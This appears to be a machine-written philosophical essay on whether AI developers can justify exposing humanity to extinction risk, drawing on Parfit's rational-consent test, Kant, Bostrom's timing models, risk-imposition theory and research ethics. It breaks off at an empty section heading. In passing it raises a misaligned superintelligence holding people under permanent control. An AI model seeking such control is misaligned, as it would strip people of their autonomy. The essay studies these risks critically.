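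Hooker (2021) is a rule consequentialist, but in *Parfit's Final Arguments in Normative Ethics* he finds the convergence unsurprising. Parfit revises each theory until it fits our considered moral beliefs, so the revised theories have similar implications. Hooker says that, by the same reasoning, Parfit should have included common-sense morality, and Parfit more or less admitted this in his last volume.

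Michael Ridge doubts there is a single set of best principles. The principles that would work best if everyone accepted them might work badly if only half of us did. If the right principles have to be best at every level of acceptance, there may be none, and then Parfit's theory would require nothing of us. Ridge proposes averaging the results over all levels, but doubts that everyone could rationally choose the principles with the best average.

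Scanlon objects to adding up benefits across people. In his theory, a principle is acceptable if nobody could reasonably reject it, and people may object only to what it would do to some individual. He would therefore not have to weigh Blue's early death against the combined claims of millions. Parfit replies with a case in which doctors can give one person twenty more years of life or a thousand people five more years each. He thinks the thousand could reasonably complain that they were losing 5,000 years between them. This is convincing when each of the thousand loses something substantial, but it is less clear that one person should die because a vast number of others would each gain a little.

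Another objection is that rational consent plays no part in explaining why acts are wrong. Gideon Rosen argues that something more basic makes them wrong, such as the pain they cause. *The Superfluity of Hypothetical Consent* describes critics who similarly say that the facts that give people reasons to refuse are what matter morally, rather than the fact that they could not rationally consent. This seems right when an act affects only one person. When people's interests conflict, as in Earthquake, asking what each of them could accept is at least a way of comparing their reasons.

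### Parfit's concession about actual consent

Susan Wolf objects that Parfit abandons Kant's respect for autonomy, because his test can permit treatment that people actually refuse. Parfit denies this, saying that many acts are wrong because people do not actually consent to them, even though they could rationally do so. To cover such acts, he suggests a Rights Principle, under which everyone has rights not to be treated "in certain ways" without their actual consent.

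This is a large concession, because it means an act can pass the Rational Consent Principle and still be wrong. A right of this kind might well protect White in Bridge. But the Rights Principle does not specify which ways of treating people need their actual consent, so we cannot use it to settle a disputed case until we know what rights people have.

Parfit is also cautious about his theory as a whole. He says we have strong reasons to accept it, not that we ought to, and that we could justifiably reject it if its implications conflicted too often with our intuitions.

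## Applying the rational-consent test to a gamble with everyone's life

Parfit asks what people could choose if they knew all the relevant facts. In Bridge this is easy to imagine, because White knows that she will die and that the five will live. When a developer trains a system that might kill everyone, nobody knows whether it will, which is the fact that matters most.

### Agreeing to a risk and agreeing to its outcome

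Suppose the developer in the standard case goes ahead and nothing goes wrong. Anyone who stood to benefit and had known this in advance would have had good reason to agree. If the system instead kills everyone, hardly anyone who had known that in advance could have agreed. So if we judge by the outcome, the developer has a 95% chance of passing the test and a 5% chance of failing it, and can find out which only by taking the risk.

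Asking whether people could consent if they knew all the facts, including how the gamble turns out, can't be the right way to apply the test. Suppose someone loads one chamber of a revolver, spins the cylinder and fires at a sleeping stranger, and the chamber turns out to be empty. Pulling the trigger was still wrong, even though a stranger who knew the chamber was empty could have agreed to it for a dollar.

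In *On What Matters*, Parfit deals with ignorance by distinguishing several senses of "wrong". The Philosophers' Magazine's *not knowing everything that matters* illustrates them with someone who takes candy from a baby for fun, unaware that the candy is poisoned. Taking the candy saves the baby's life, so the act is not wrong in the fact-relative sense. But it is wrong in the belief-relative sense, because it would be wrong if the thief's beliefs were true. The evidence-relative sense depends on what people have decisive reason to believe. Someone who sees a label saying that the candy is poisonous to infants, and kindly lets the baby keep it, acts wrongly in this sense.

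*A Dilemma for Parfit's Conception of Normativity* (Kiesewetter, 2012) describes Parfit's main example, in which a hundred miners are all in shaft A or all in shaft B, but we don't know which. Floodwater is rising, and we must flood one shaft or both. Flooding one gives us a 50% chance of saving all the miners and a 50% chance of killing them all, while flooding both will certainly save 90. Flooding both is the only responsible choice, even though we can be sure it is not the best one, because we would flood only the empty shaft if we knew where the miners were.

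The miners could rationally consent to it as long as nobody knows which ten will die, because each would have a 90% chance of living instead of 50%. If they knew all the facts, they would have decisive reason to insist on the empty shaft.

A pause in AI development can be like flooding both shafts. If we knew the next system was safe, a pause would only delay its benefits, and if we knew it was deadly and beyond repair, we would never launch it. While we don't know, people can have good reason to prefer a pause, even though some of them will die before the benefits arrive.

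Parfit says that we can ignore the fact-relative sense when we are deciding what to do. This is a difficulty for his theory, because he also thinks that reasons come from facts, whether or not anyone knows them. On his view, a false belief can give us only an "apparent reason", which has no normative force. Kiesewetter objects that what we ought to do on the evidence clearly matters to anyone deciding about the miners, and that merely apparent reasons cannot explain why.

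A workable way to repair the consent test is to ask what people would have sufficient reason to accept if they knew everything anyone could find out before the launch, including the odds. This departs from Parfit's wording, but the test would otherwise be useless to the people who have to decide.

The odds assigned to the gamble have to reflect what the developer knows, which is usually far more than the public does. The Philosophers' Magazine distinguishes the evidence that is available from the evidence available to a particular person. If only public evidence counted, a developer could make its gamble acceptable by hiding a bad test result. The odds probably also have to reflect what the developer could easily have learned by running a test it chose to skip.

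### Risky surgery

The best argument that people could accept the gamble comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose earlier work did much to persuade people that AI might cause human extinction. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) says he thinks building superintelligence is more like "risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise prove fatal" than like Russian roulette. The condition is ordinary human mortality.

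His simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. Without it, he takes the average person to have 40 years left, which is roughly world life expectancy at birth (73) minus the median age (a little over 30). If the launch succeeds, he assumes that medicine will keep everyone's yearly risk of dying at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. That risk is about 0.07%, and at that rate people would live for about 1,400 years on average. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone immediately, launching raises life expectancy when:

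(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This is true whenever x is below about 97%. That limit depends heavily on the size of the benefit from success. If success raised life expectancy from 40 years to only 60, the limit would be 1 − 40/60, or about 33%. If it also made each year of life twice as good, the limit would rise to about 67%.

The standard case easily passes the rational-consent test. A 5% chance of immediate death lowers the average person's life expectancy by two years, so the gamble raises life expectancy overall if success would add slightly more than two years to the average life. Cures for a few major diseases might add that much.

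The launch could also be delayed, so Bostrom works out how long to wait if safety improves with time. Each year of waiting adds about a 2.5% chance that the average person dies before the launch, so waiting is worthwhile only while it reduces the risk of catastrophe by roughly as much. If the risk starts at 50% and safety work cuts it by a tenth each year, his formula gives a best delay of about nine years, and the launch would still carry a risk of about 19%. If the risk starts at 5%, waiting is worthwhile only if safety work cuts it by more than about 37% a year, and even then the best delay is less than a year.

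These results assume that a year of life in the distant future is worth as much as a year of life now. If people discount future years at 3% annually, one of the rates Bostrom uses, the limit in the simple model falls from 97% to about 44%. People may also value extra years less the more they already have. Bostrom points out that few of us would toss a coin to double our remaining lifespan or die at once. Allowing for such preferences makes the best delays somewhat longer.

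In his most detailed models, it is better to reach the necessary capability quickly and then pause, often for months or a few years, before full deployment. Researchers could use the pause to study the actual system instead of its weaker predecessors.

Bostrom considers only people alive now, which leaves out future generations, whose value would change the calculation. He also says that the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. Nobody fully controls the timing, and a badly designed pause might push development towards less scrupulous groups or become a permanent ban.

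A Kantian would add that the only harm the model includes is death. Bostrom notes that the tolerable chance of a misaligned superintelligence could be even higher than his figures, because such a system might leave some people alive. But someone who lived for centuries under an AI's permanent control might lose much of their capacity to set their own ends, which Kant's formula protects and years of life do not measure.

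### When the average person gains and others lose

Surgery normally puts only the patient with the disease at risk, whereas launching superintelligence would put everyone at risk at once, including people in excellent health. Bostrom acknowledges that people's interests conflict. Other things being equal, people who are old, sick or poor should want an earlier launch, because they have less to lose and may not live to see a later one.

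A gamble can be good on average without being good for each person. Suppose, for example, that success would add 20 years to the life of everyone who receives the benefits, and that the risk of killing everyone is 30%. Someone with 40 years left who would receive the benefits could then expect 42 years on average (70% of 60).

| Person | Years left without the launch | Expected years with the launch | Difference |
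|---|---|---|---|
| Average person | 40 | 42 | +2 |
| Aged 80 | 8 | 19.6 | +11.6 |
| Aged 20 | 60 | 56 | −4 |
| Average person who gets none of the benefits | 40 | 28 | −12 |

If everyone gets the benefits, the launch increases the total number of years people can expect to live, but anyone with more than about 47 years left can expect to lose years. If people's only reasons are self-interested, a 20-year-old could not rationally consent, so the test forbids the launch even though it raises the total.

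The test also forbids declining to launch, which creates the same deadlock as in Earthquake. If only self-interested reasons count, the 80-year-old could not rationally agree to give up 11.6 years so that younger people could avoid the danger. Parfit applies his principle to people we fail to save as well as to people we harm, so it covers declining to launch even if a developer says that this isn't a way of treating anybody.

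Parfit's wider view of reasons offers a solution. If you could rationally consent to losing your leg to save a stranger's life, a 20-year-old could presumably accept the loss of four expected years when many older people would gain more. An 80-year-old might equally have sufficient reason to wait for a grandchild's sake. Both launching and waiting might then pass the test, leaving the developer free to choose either.

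It is harder to show that people who get none of the benefits could rationally consent. Each of them loses 12 expected years, while everyone else gains two on average. If more than one person in seven were excluded from the benefits, and they were otherwise typical, the launch would reduce average life expectancy, and nobody could cite the total years of life gained as a reason to accept the sacrifice.

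At the 5% risk in the standard case, the same 20-year benefit would leave both the young and the old better off. The 20-year-old could expect 76 more years instead of 60. Only people who got no benefit would lose, and a typical one could expect 38 more years instead of 40. The average would rise even if nearly nine in ten people got no benefit. Parfit's view might allow that these people could rationally accept such a small loss for others' sake, but it is hard to believe that this would permit the developer to impose it on them.

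If success added 1,400 years to people's lives, accepting a 5% risk of catastrophe would benefit people of every age, provided they lived long enough to receive those years, but they would still disagree about when to take the risk. Suppose a two-year pause would cut it from 5% to 1%. On Bostrom's figures, a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country has roughly a 0.14% chance of dying during the pause, so waiting is strongly in their interest. Someone who can expect eight more years has about a 22% chance of dying in that time, if their yearly risk stays constant, and would do much better to launch now. An average death rate of 2.5% a year is far from either person's risk.

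### What a count of years leaves out

In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström finds it shocking that Bostrom says nothing about consent. He accepts that requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, but thinks developers should have the agreement of at least a solid majority of the world's population. When an online commenter complained that the surgery analogy left out the patient's preferences, Bostrom replied that the patient would presumably make the final decision and could use an analysis of the trade-offs to inform it. He added that the analysis is useful whoever ought to decide. This is a fair defence of the paper, but it doesn't give a developer the authority to decide for the patient.

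Häggström also thinks that Bostrom misjudges what people want. If you asked ordinary people what chance of an AI apocalypse in 2030 they would accept in exchange for living to 1,000, he expects that they would find the question absurd rather than answer 95% or even 1%. He says it would be a kind of paternalism to reply that people are confused about their own preferences, and he does not favour paternalism that would mean a 95% chance that everyone dies. He also calls Bostrom's focus on existing people a "deniability clause" that lets Bostrom disown the reckless advice readers may take from the paper.

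Parfit does not base reasons on desires, so he can allow that people sometimes don't want what they have good reason to accept. But nobody can assume that years of healthy life are the only thing worth wanting. Bostrom also considers people's concern for one another, but suggests that it mostly cancels out because the old and the young care about each other.

That may be right about when to launch, but a 5% chance that everyone dies is worse for a parent than a 5% chance that only the parent dies. A dying parent can take comfort in knowing that their children will live, and nobody has that comfort if everyone dies together. The model treats the two risks as equally bad for the parent because it counts only the parent's own years.

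Another online critic pointed out that the simple model gives the same value to a launch with a 97% chance of killing everyone as to a plan that would certainly kill 97% of people so that the other 3% could live for 1,400 years. Bostrom more or less says so in a footnote, where he lets x stand for the expected fraction of the population that dies. The critic thought that most people would find the plan morally reprehensible, and that the launch was if anything worse, because the plan's survivors could at least have descendants.

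Bostrom replied that the simple model shows only when a launch would raise life expectancy, not that a 97% risk is acceptable, and that his later models include more considerations. He thought killing a random part of the population might differ morally from allowing technological progress to continue, even if the numbers were the same. He also noted that a lottery for survival would have very unequal results, which some egalitarians would object to even if everyone had started with the same chance.

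The reply about allowing progress would suit a government that decided not to ban AI, but a developer builds the system, which is more than allowing progress. The comparison also does not depend on the extreme figure of 97%, since the standard case corresponds to a plan to choose 400 million people by lot and kill them so that the rest can live longer.

It is hard to distinguish the lottery from the launch using Parfit's test. Before the draw, each person faces the same 5% chance of death and the same hope of a longer life as in the launch, so anyone with sufficient self-interested reason to accept the launch would have similar reason to accept the lottery. If the lottery is monstrous and the launch is not, the difference must lie in something other than each person's odds. One possible difference is that people running a lottery select victims, whereas a developer exposes everyone, including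 itself, to the same danger. That makes the launch less like sacrificing some people for others, though it does not reduce the danger.

### How much risk, and how many times

In *Should GPT exist?*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed the term "Faust parameter" for the highest chance of existential catastrophe a person would accept in order for all of us to learn the answers to humanity's greatest questions. He wrote in February 2023, while working on safety at OpenAI, that his own "might be as high as 0.02", or 2%.

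Some readers took this figure of about 2% for Aaronson's estimate of the danger. In *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, he explained that it was not, and separately estimated the chance that the race to build generative AI would play a central part in human extinction, also at about 2%. He thought the race was at least as likely to play a central part in saving humanity, and favoured going ahead with "extreme caution".

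A Faust parameter depends on the person and on the prize. Aaronson would very much like to know the true quantum theory of gravity, but a farmer in Malawi may not care about it. On Parfit's view, the farmer's indifference would not settle the matter, but it is hard to see how such knowledge could give the farmer sufficient reason to accept a one-in-fifty chance that the whole family dies. Cures for diseases would give the farmer a better reason. Whatever the prize, a developer cannot pass the test by using its own Faust parameter, since the test concerns what everyone at risk could accept.

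*Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (Häggström, 2025) uses the term more broadly, for the highest risk of extinction at which someone would let AI development continue. Häggström gives no figure of his own but says it is far below the present danger, which he puts at well over 10%. He also warns against applying the figure to one release at a time. If a 2% risk is acceptable for one model, it would presumably be acceptable for the next, and for every rival company's models too. After 35 releases, each with an independent 2% risk, the chance that humanity has survived is 0.98^35, or about 49%. To keep the total risk across all 35 at 2%, each release could carry a risk of only about one in 1,700.

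This calculation assumes that the risks are independent. If they all depended on one uncertainty, such as whether current safety methods work at all, surviving the first few releases would be evidence that the methods do work, and the total risk would be lower. But survival is weaker evidence when each model is much more capable than the last, because a method that controls a weak system may fail on a strong one.

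The test therefore has to cover the whole series of releases as well as each one, just as a patient deciding about surgery needs to know how many operations there will be. Bostrom's simple model has a single launch and a single enormous gain, but any later launch would have to be justified by what it added. Later launches would also put more at stake. A 2% risk of death reduces expected life by less than ten months for someone with 40 years left, but by 28 years for someone with 1,400 years left because of an earlier success.

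## Whether hypothetical consent can stand in for actual consent

Even if everyone on Earth would have good reason to accept a 5% chance of death from AI in exchange for a much longer life, they haven't accepted it. Hypothetical consent is agreement that people would or could have given under stated conditions but have not given, and it is puzzling why it would justify anything. Enoch (2017), in *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*, compares relying on it to telling a thirsty person that there would have been water if things had been different.

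### An agreement nobody made

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin objected to John Rawls's method of defending principles of justice by asking what people would choose if they did not know their own place in society. In a passage quoted in *Hypothetical Consent and Justification* (Stark 2000), Dworkin says that a hypothetical contract is "no contract at all", rather than a weaker version of a real one. If people would have agreed to a rule, their reasons for agreeing may also be reasons to enforce it. An actual agreement would add a further reason, but the fact that they would have agreed does not. On this view, a developer who says that everyone would have agreed to the gamble is only saying that it is a good gamble.

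Stark answers that the objection assumes hypothetical consent is supposed to work like a promise. Most moral duties do not come from promises. For example, we must not hurt people unnecessarily, whether or not we ever agreed not to. Some theories use an imagined agreement to work out which moral principles everyone has reason to accept, which does not require a real contract. In *Hypothetical Consent and Political Legitimacy*, Stark argues that hypothetical consent can also make political arrangements legitimate, even if it cannot oblige anyone to obey.

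This is a good defence of Parfit's method, which also asks what principles everyone could choose. It helps the developer less, because people might choose a principle that requires others to ask them first. Hardly anyone would want to live under a rule that let surgeons operate, without asking, on whoever had good reason to want the operation. A developer who appeals to hypothetical agreement therefore has to show that people would accept a rule letting developers take such gambles without asking, which is harder than showing that they would accept this particular gamble.

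### What emergency surgery allows

Hospitals act on hypothetical consent. In Enoch's main example, an unconscious patient needs a blood transfusion to survive. Doctors normally need permission for this, and she can't give it, but it seems permissible for them to go ahead because she would have agreed.

Dworkin's objection applies here too, because the patient's wish to live is already a reason to treat her. Enoch replies that she might have agreed out of fear, out of duty to her family or in order to finish a philosophy paper, and the doctor only needs to know that she would have agreed for some reason. Enoch admits that this reply may not work when the question is what someone would accept if they were *rational*, because that may just be a way of asking what reasons they have. A developer who relied on Parfit's test would face the same difficulty.

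Enoch then compares an unconscious patient who is a committed Christian Scientist and would refuse a transfusion on religious grounds with a patient who would refuse only because of a fear of needles that he wishes he didn't have. Survival may be equally good for both, but treating the Christian Scientist is more troubling because it overrides a commitment at the centre of her life. Enoch calls this concern *nonalienation* and distinguishes it from *sovereignty*, which is having the final say over something. A daughter who won't pass her father the salt because she is worried about his health doesn't threaten anything central to his life, but the decision was his to make. Hypothetical consent can help a doctor respect an unconscious patient's deepest commitments, but it cannot replace the decision of someone who is awake and entitled to decide, let alone override a refusal.

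These cases suggest that hypothetical consent is enough when nobody can ask the patient, the treatment is for their own good, waiting to ask would be worse for them, and nothing indicates that they would refuse.

A developer could ask most of the adults it puts at risk. Asking billions of people would be very difficult, but a surgeon may not operate on patients without their consent just because the waiting room is too crowded to ask everyone. Babies and people not yet born are more like the unconscious patient, who cannot be asked. But parents usually decide for babies, and no parent has appointed the developer to decide instead.

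Whether the gamble is for people's own good depends on the version. Surgeons earn money from operations that help their patients, so a developer's wish for profit does not by itself rule out hypothetical consent. But in the profit version, the developer would run the risk even if the system did nothing for the people exposed to it. The benevolent version comes closer to being for people's own good, but some of the people it endangers may never receive the cures, whereas a transfusion endangers only the patient who receives it.

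The benevolent developer's strongest argument is that waiting does harm, since people will die of diseases that a successful system might have cured. But the relevant delay is only the time needed to ask for consent. If the average person has a 2.5% chance of dying each year, as Bostrom assumes, a six-month worldwide consultation would add about 1.25 percentage points to their chance of dying before the launch. That loss is real, and much larger for the very old, but a surgeon still has to ask a conscious patient who is slowly getting worse. In the strategic version, the developer may fear that a rival will launch during the consultation, but this is a reason to hurry only if the rival's system would be more dangerous.

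There are also signs of refusal. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic over the danger, and other people campaign for a halt. We would need polls to know how many people agree with them. Most parents do not regard wanting their children to survive as an affliction, which makes this fear different from a fear of needles, though a developer might compare the two. Enoch also suggests that we may not want the state to decide which of its citizens' commitments are central and which are superficial. A company that stands to profit from the answer would be an even worse judge.

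Enoch's remaining example shows how hypothetical consent might sometimes justify acting against what someone wants now. You are about to cross a bridge that you don't know is unstable. I can't warn you because we don't share a language, so I hold you back until an interpreter arrives. This seems permissible partly because you will soon be able to decide for yourself. A pause in AI development is more like this than a launch is. People who want the launch can still have it after a pause, if they live that long, but nobody could reconsider a launch that killed everyone.

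### The paralysis problem

The developer's best argument for something weaker than actual consent is that everyone imposes risks on people who have not agreed to them. *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right Against Risk Imposition* (Smith 2024) gives the example of making toast, which creates a risk, in the order of one in billions, of a fire that kills a neighbour. If we had a right against every such risk, making toast and driving would both violate it. Philosophers call this the paralysis problem. But we can hardly give up the right altogether, since playing Russian roulette on a sleeping man seems to violate his rights even if the chamber is empty.

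Smith describes two problems with the obvious solution, which is to say that a risk violates someone's rights only if it is above some threshold, such as one in 500,000. Suppose that one of 100,000 six-chambered revolvers contains a single bullet, and someone picks a revolver at random, spins the cylinder and fires at a stranger. The risk is one in 600,000, which is below the threshold, but firing is still plainly wrong, and we could justifiably use force to stop it.

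The other problem, raised by the philosopher David McCarthy, is that a threshold favours spreading a risk across many people. Someone can dispose of a toxic chemical by dumping it in a pond, which gives one neighbour a one-in-a-thousand chance of harm, or in a river, which gives each of a million people a one-in-a-million chance. If the threshold lies between these figures, only dumping in the pond violates anyone's rights. But if the million risks are independent, there is about a 63% chance that dumping in the river harms at least one person.

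The standard case would exceed any plausible threshold, since its 5% risk to each person is 25,000 times the limit of one in 500,000. But a developer could split its programme into many small releases that each fell below the limit.

Another strategy gives up the idea that rights are absolute and requires people who infringe them to pay compensation. *A Right Against Risk Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis* (2016) finds serious practical problems with both this strategy and the threshold. It concludes that the paralysis problem seems fatal to a right against risk unless someone can adequately explain where the threshold lies. Compensation works well enough for a dented car, but after human extinction nobody would be left to pay or receive it. A developer could pay everyone in advance, but it would be setting the price of their lives without asking for their consent.

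McCarthy accepts that every imposed risk infringes a right, even the risk from making toast, but thinks that good enough reasons can justify the infringement. For example, if you suddenly fall ill and can survive only by taking a drug from someone else's stockpile, you may take it without permission. Smith finds it jarring that a desire for toast could also outweigh a right, because this makes rights very easy to override.

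McCarthy also has to explain why making toast is permissible when low-risk Russian roulette is not, and suggests that only the roulette player intends the risk. Smith answers by imagining a man with a broken toaster who agrees to play low-risk roulette on a stranger if someone makes him toast. The man only wants the toast, but Smith thinks that his "willingness to impose this risk for a trivial payoff" is little better than wanting to impose it. The man might be glad to learn that the revolver was empty, provided he still got his toast. This weakens a defence the developer could give in the profit version, that it would be glad to learn there was no danger.

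Smith's own solution is to distinguish how probable a harm is from how normal it would be. If a toaster kills the neighbour, something has gone wrong that needs explaining, whereas a revolver that fires when the loaded chamber comes up has worked normally. A catastrophe caused by superintelligence might be more like the revolver. Evan Hubinger says there is not yet a plan for aligning superintelligence, and if nobody knows how to make a system safe, it could be dangerous without a freak accident.

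### Whether what excuses driving excuses an extinction risk

In *Risk and Rights*, Steigleder (2012) draws on Kant to propose a solution to the paralysis problem. On this account, others violate our rights if they put us at risk of a relevant harm and lack sufficient reasons for doing so, but we also have a right, within limits, to do things that impose risks on them. Steigleder therefore distinguishes risks that we could not generally forbid without restricting people's freedom too much (F-risks) from risks that we could not generally permit without harming people's well-being too much (W-risks). Imposing a W-risk requires sufficient reasons.

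Driving is presumably an F-risk, because a general ban would make it very hard for many people to work, see their families or reach a hospital. A ban on training systems with a 5% chance of killing everyone would mainly restrict a few companies and states. Others might lose the benefits they hoped for, but they could go on living as they do now. So the standard case seems to involve a W-risk.

Steigleder allows us to take someone's property when that is necessary to save another person's life, but only if the owner can survive without it. This makes McCarthy's drug case less useful to a benevolent developer, which also wants to save lives but risks the lives of the people it would be taking from. Steigleder also holds that nobody may sacrifice one person for any number of others. However, imposing a risk on someone is not obviously the same as sacrificing them.

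The philosopher James Lenman puts more weight on probability. He contrasts a careful driver who imposes a one-in-a-million risk of death on people in the countryside with a careful hobbyist whose kitchen explosions impose a one-in-ten risk on the neighbours. He thinks the drive's low risk is a large part of why it is permissible and the explosions are not. The risk in the standard case is half the kitchen risk and 50,000 times the driving risk.

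But Burri (2022), in *Conceptualising morally permissible risk imposition without quantified individual risks*, points out that Lenman simply stipulates these figures. A real dog owner might learn that there is one serious accident for every million hours of dog-walking in the country, but would still not know the risk of walking one particular pit bull, because too many features of the dog, the owner and the neighbourhood are hard to quantify. Burri concludes that whether someone may impose a risk should not depend on a figure for that individual risk, though statistics about broader groups can still be useful.

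The 5% in the standard case is also a stipulation, and real developers know less than the dog owner, because there are no accident statistics for superintelligence. Neither a developer nor its critics can show whether the risk is above or below a threshold, so a threshold is a poor guide, but that does not excuse the developer. Steigleder counts any realistic possibility of harm as a risk, even if nobody can give it a number, so a developer would still need sufficient reasons for imposing it.

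A strict requirement of actual consent also seems to forbid having children, since every child will suffer some harm and eventually die, and nobody can ask children beforehand whether they want to be born. If everyone obeyed it, humanity would die out within a lifetime. It would therefore be very odd to use this requirement to condemn developers for risking extinction.

The conditions for emergency surgery suggest a better principle, which is to require actual consent only from people who could be asked. Parents cannot ask a future child for permission, waiting does not help, and most parents have no reason to expect that their child will wish not to have been born. It is harder to say that they have a child for the child's own good, since a child who is never conceived misses nothing. But the principle still avoids condemning parents, and it would require the developer to get actual consent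 from most of the people it puts at risk.

The paralysis problem refutes the claim that every risk requires everyone's permission, but it gives little support to the developer. We tolerate driving because each journey carries a small risk, most people exposed to traffic also benefit from it, drivers have to follow public rules, and a ban would disrupt most people's lives. The developer can point out that banning its work would lead to deaths, as banning ambulances would. That is a reason not to let any one person veto AI development, but it does not follow that one company may decide for everyone.

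### What people may agree to

Even if the developer asked and everyone said yes, that might not be enough on Kant's view, because he limits what people may agree to do to themselves. In the *Doctrine of Virtue* (1797), which Ethics of Suicide's *Immanuel Kant* reprints in part, he condemns suicide, castration for the sake of a singing career, and giving away or selling a tooth for transplantation into someone else's mouth. He says that people who use themselves merely as a means to whatever they happen to want degrade the humanity in their own person. He allows people to have a dying organ amputated and to cut off their hair, though he thinks selling the hair is not entirely blameless.

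Kant does not treat every risk to life as suicide. In his lectures he calls soldiers who fall in battle "victims of fate". He also holds that people who shorten their lives by excess are partly to blame for their deaths but are not suicides, because they do not intend to die. So a risk of death does not by itself make it wrong to accept a gamble. Our reason for accepting it could still matter, and a one-in-twenty chance of death looks harder to justify for money than for a cure.

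Kant's closest discussion of such a gamble concerns inoculation against smallpox. Before vaccination with cowpox became common, doctors protected healthy people by infecting them with material from a smallpox patient, which usually caused a milder illness. Kant says that anyone who chooses this "risks his life on an uncertainty", even though he does so to preserve it. He finds this more doubtful than going to sea, because a sailor does not create the storm. He asks whether inoculation is permissible but does not answer.

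The question is one of several "casuistical questions" that Kant adds to his discussions of particular duties. Others concern a man with rabies who kills himself to avoid harming anyone, and a king who carries poison into battle in case the enemy captures him. *Kant's Casuistical Questions* reports that scholars disagree about the purpose of these questions, and interprets them as examples of the moral difficulties that people typically face. Hervé (2024), in *Kant à l'épreuve de l'inoculation de la petite vérole*, thinks that Kant leaves the question open because each person has to judge for themselves what they owe themselves.

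Inoculation offered favorable odds. Hervé gives a death rate of 10–20% for natural smallpox and between one in 400 and one in 50 for inoculation, so even the worst inoculation figure is less than half the risk in the standard case. Hervé argues that this comparison might persuade a utilitarian but has no place in Kant's moral reasoning. That seems too strong, because Kant accepts amputation when an organ endangers life, and it is hard to see how a patient could decide on one without comparing dangers. His worry about inoculation seems to be that a healthy person brings on a disease they might never have caught. An AI developer likewise creates the danger, though Bostrom would say that nobody is healthy in the relevant sense, since we are all going to die.

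In August 1799 a young count, Fabian Emil zu Dohna, wrote to Kant that his bride had decided to be inoculated against smallpox and asked "what the law says". Johann Juncker, a professor of medicine who was planning a campaign to eradicate the disease, wrote twice to ask whether inoculation was moral. Kant drafted a reply in 1800 but never finished it.

Schulting (2025), in *Vaccination, Autonomy, and ‘Moral Recklessness’*, translates several of the surviving notes. In one, Kant accepts that leaving smallpox to nature is more dangerous than inoculation, but still asks whether people may inoculate themselves and "others who cannot judge for themselves (children)". He says the "moral recklessness", meaning the danger of doing wrong, is greater than the physical danger. In other notes he suggests that providence intended smallpox and war to keep the population down, an argument nobody would now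 give for refusing treatment.

According to a sentence in one note, inoculation is permissible because the government recommends it for everyone. The Kant scholar Reinhard Brandt takes this to mean that the government's recommendation relieves individuals of the decision. Schulting disagrees, because the sentence is in quotation marks and mentions only a recommendation, not a requirement. Schulting is arguing against compulsory vaccination and so has an interest in this reading, but Hervé also thinks that Kant was probably quoting an official document. The note is therefore weak evidence that a government's approval could make a developer's gamble permissible.

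Another of the notes, which Hervé quotes in French, closely resembles the benevolent version of the standard case. Kant asks whether we may put other people in danger, "with or without" their consent, to bring about some good for humanity that is impossible without the danger. Hervé thinks Kant struggled to answer because his ethics begins with what each person may will for themselves, whereas mass inoculation means deciding for other people, including some who cannot consent. Unfinished drafts are weak evidence of a philosopher's considered view, but if Kant meant the words "with or without", he did not think consent was enough to settle whether we may endanger people.

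## AI development as an experiment on people who have not agreed

Kant asked whether we may endanger other people to benefit humanity. The codes that govern medical research now usually allow this only if those people agree first. Some critics think similar rules should bind AI developers, because developers are also experimenting on people.

In *Is Artificial Superintelligence Research Ethical?* (2013), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy compared research on artificial general intelligence with medical and psychological experiments that societies ban or restrict because of what they might do to their subjects. He proposed that boards of experts review AI projects, as boards already review medical ones, and that projects likely to produce uncontrolled general intelligence lose their funding or face a ban. On the podcast The Great Simplification (2026), he went further and called for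 a permanent ban on general superintelligence.

In Issues in Science and Technology's *AI Lacks Ethic Checks for Human Experimentation*, Linnet Taylor calls generative AI "an extreme case of unregulated experimentation-as-innovation". Taylor is referring to harms that have already happened, such as lawyers filing briefs that cite invented cases. Truthdig's *The Madness of the Race to Build Artificial General Intelligence* concerns much greater dangers, and describes a hypothetical neighbour whose home chemistry experiment might help to cure cancer or might level the apartment complex. In CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path*, Dario Amodei accepts the description, saying "I think it is an experiment" and adding that Anthropic is trying to put guardrails on it.

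If AI development is literally an experiment on people who have not agreed to it, that matters a great deal to a Kantian. Experimenters use their subjects because they need them to produce results. An experiment on all of humanity would therefore use even the farmer in Malawi, who otherwise seems to have no part in a developer's plans.

### Who the subjects are

An experiment is an intervention with uncertain results, which someone observes in order to learn. Training and evaluating an AI model both fit this definition, because developers cannot fully predict what a new model will be able to do, and they set it tasks and measure how it behaves to find out. But the subject of these experiments is the model. Members of the public are more like the neighbours of a laboratory, who may die if it explodes but are not part of the study.

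Releasing a model, however, can be an experiment on people. Taylor describes how software companies keep their products in "continual beta", releasing them unfinished and watching what happens. A company that studies its customers' conversations to see how its model behaves is experimenting on those customers. It isn't observing the farmer, who isn't a customer. It also doesn't hope to learn anything from a catastrophe, since nobody would be left to study the results. The charge of experimentation is therefore literally true only for the customers, although developers endanger everyone.

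A broader definition makes everyone a subject. In *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology*, van de Poel (2015) calls a technology experimental if people have too little experience of operating it to judge its benefits and risks from that experience. A bridge of a familiar design is not experimental, but Google Glass was. After fifty years, nuclear power was no longer experimental in some respects, but storing its waste for up to 10,000 years still was. Introducing an experimental technology amounts to an experiment on society even if nobody intends one, and superintelligence would clearly be experimental in this sense.

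The Belmont Report, which a US national commission published in 1979, defines research more narrowly, as activity designed to produce general knowledge. It says that a procedure does not count as research just because it is new or untested. A developer could therefore reply that it is selling a product, not doing research. But if that were enough to escape the rules, a company that monitored the effects of a dangerous system would need permission to release it, while a less careful company that never checked them would not. The report partly addresses this problem by saying that radically new procedures should undergo formal research early.

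Research codes protect people from being used as a source of data and from being exposed to dangers they have not chosen. The farmer needs only the second protection, but needs it as much as any research subject does.

### What the research codes require

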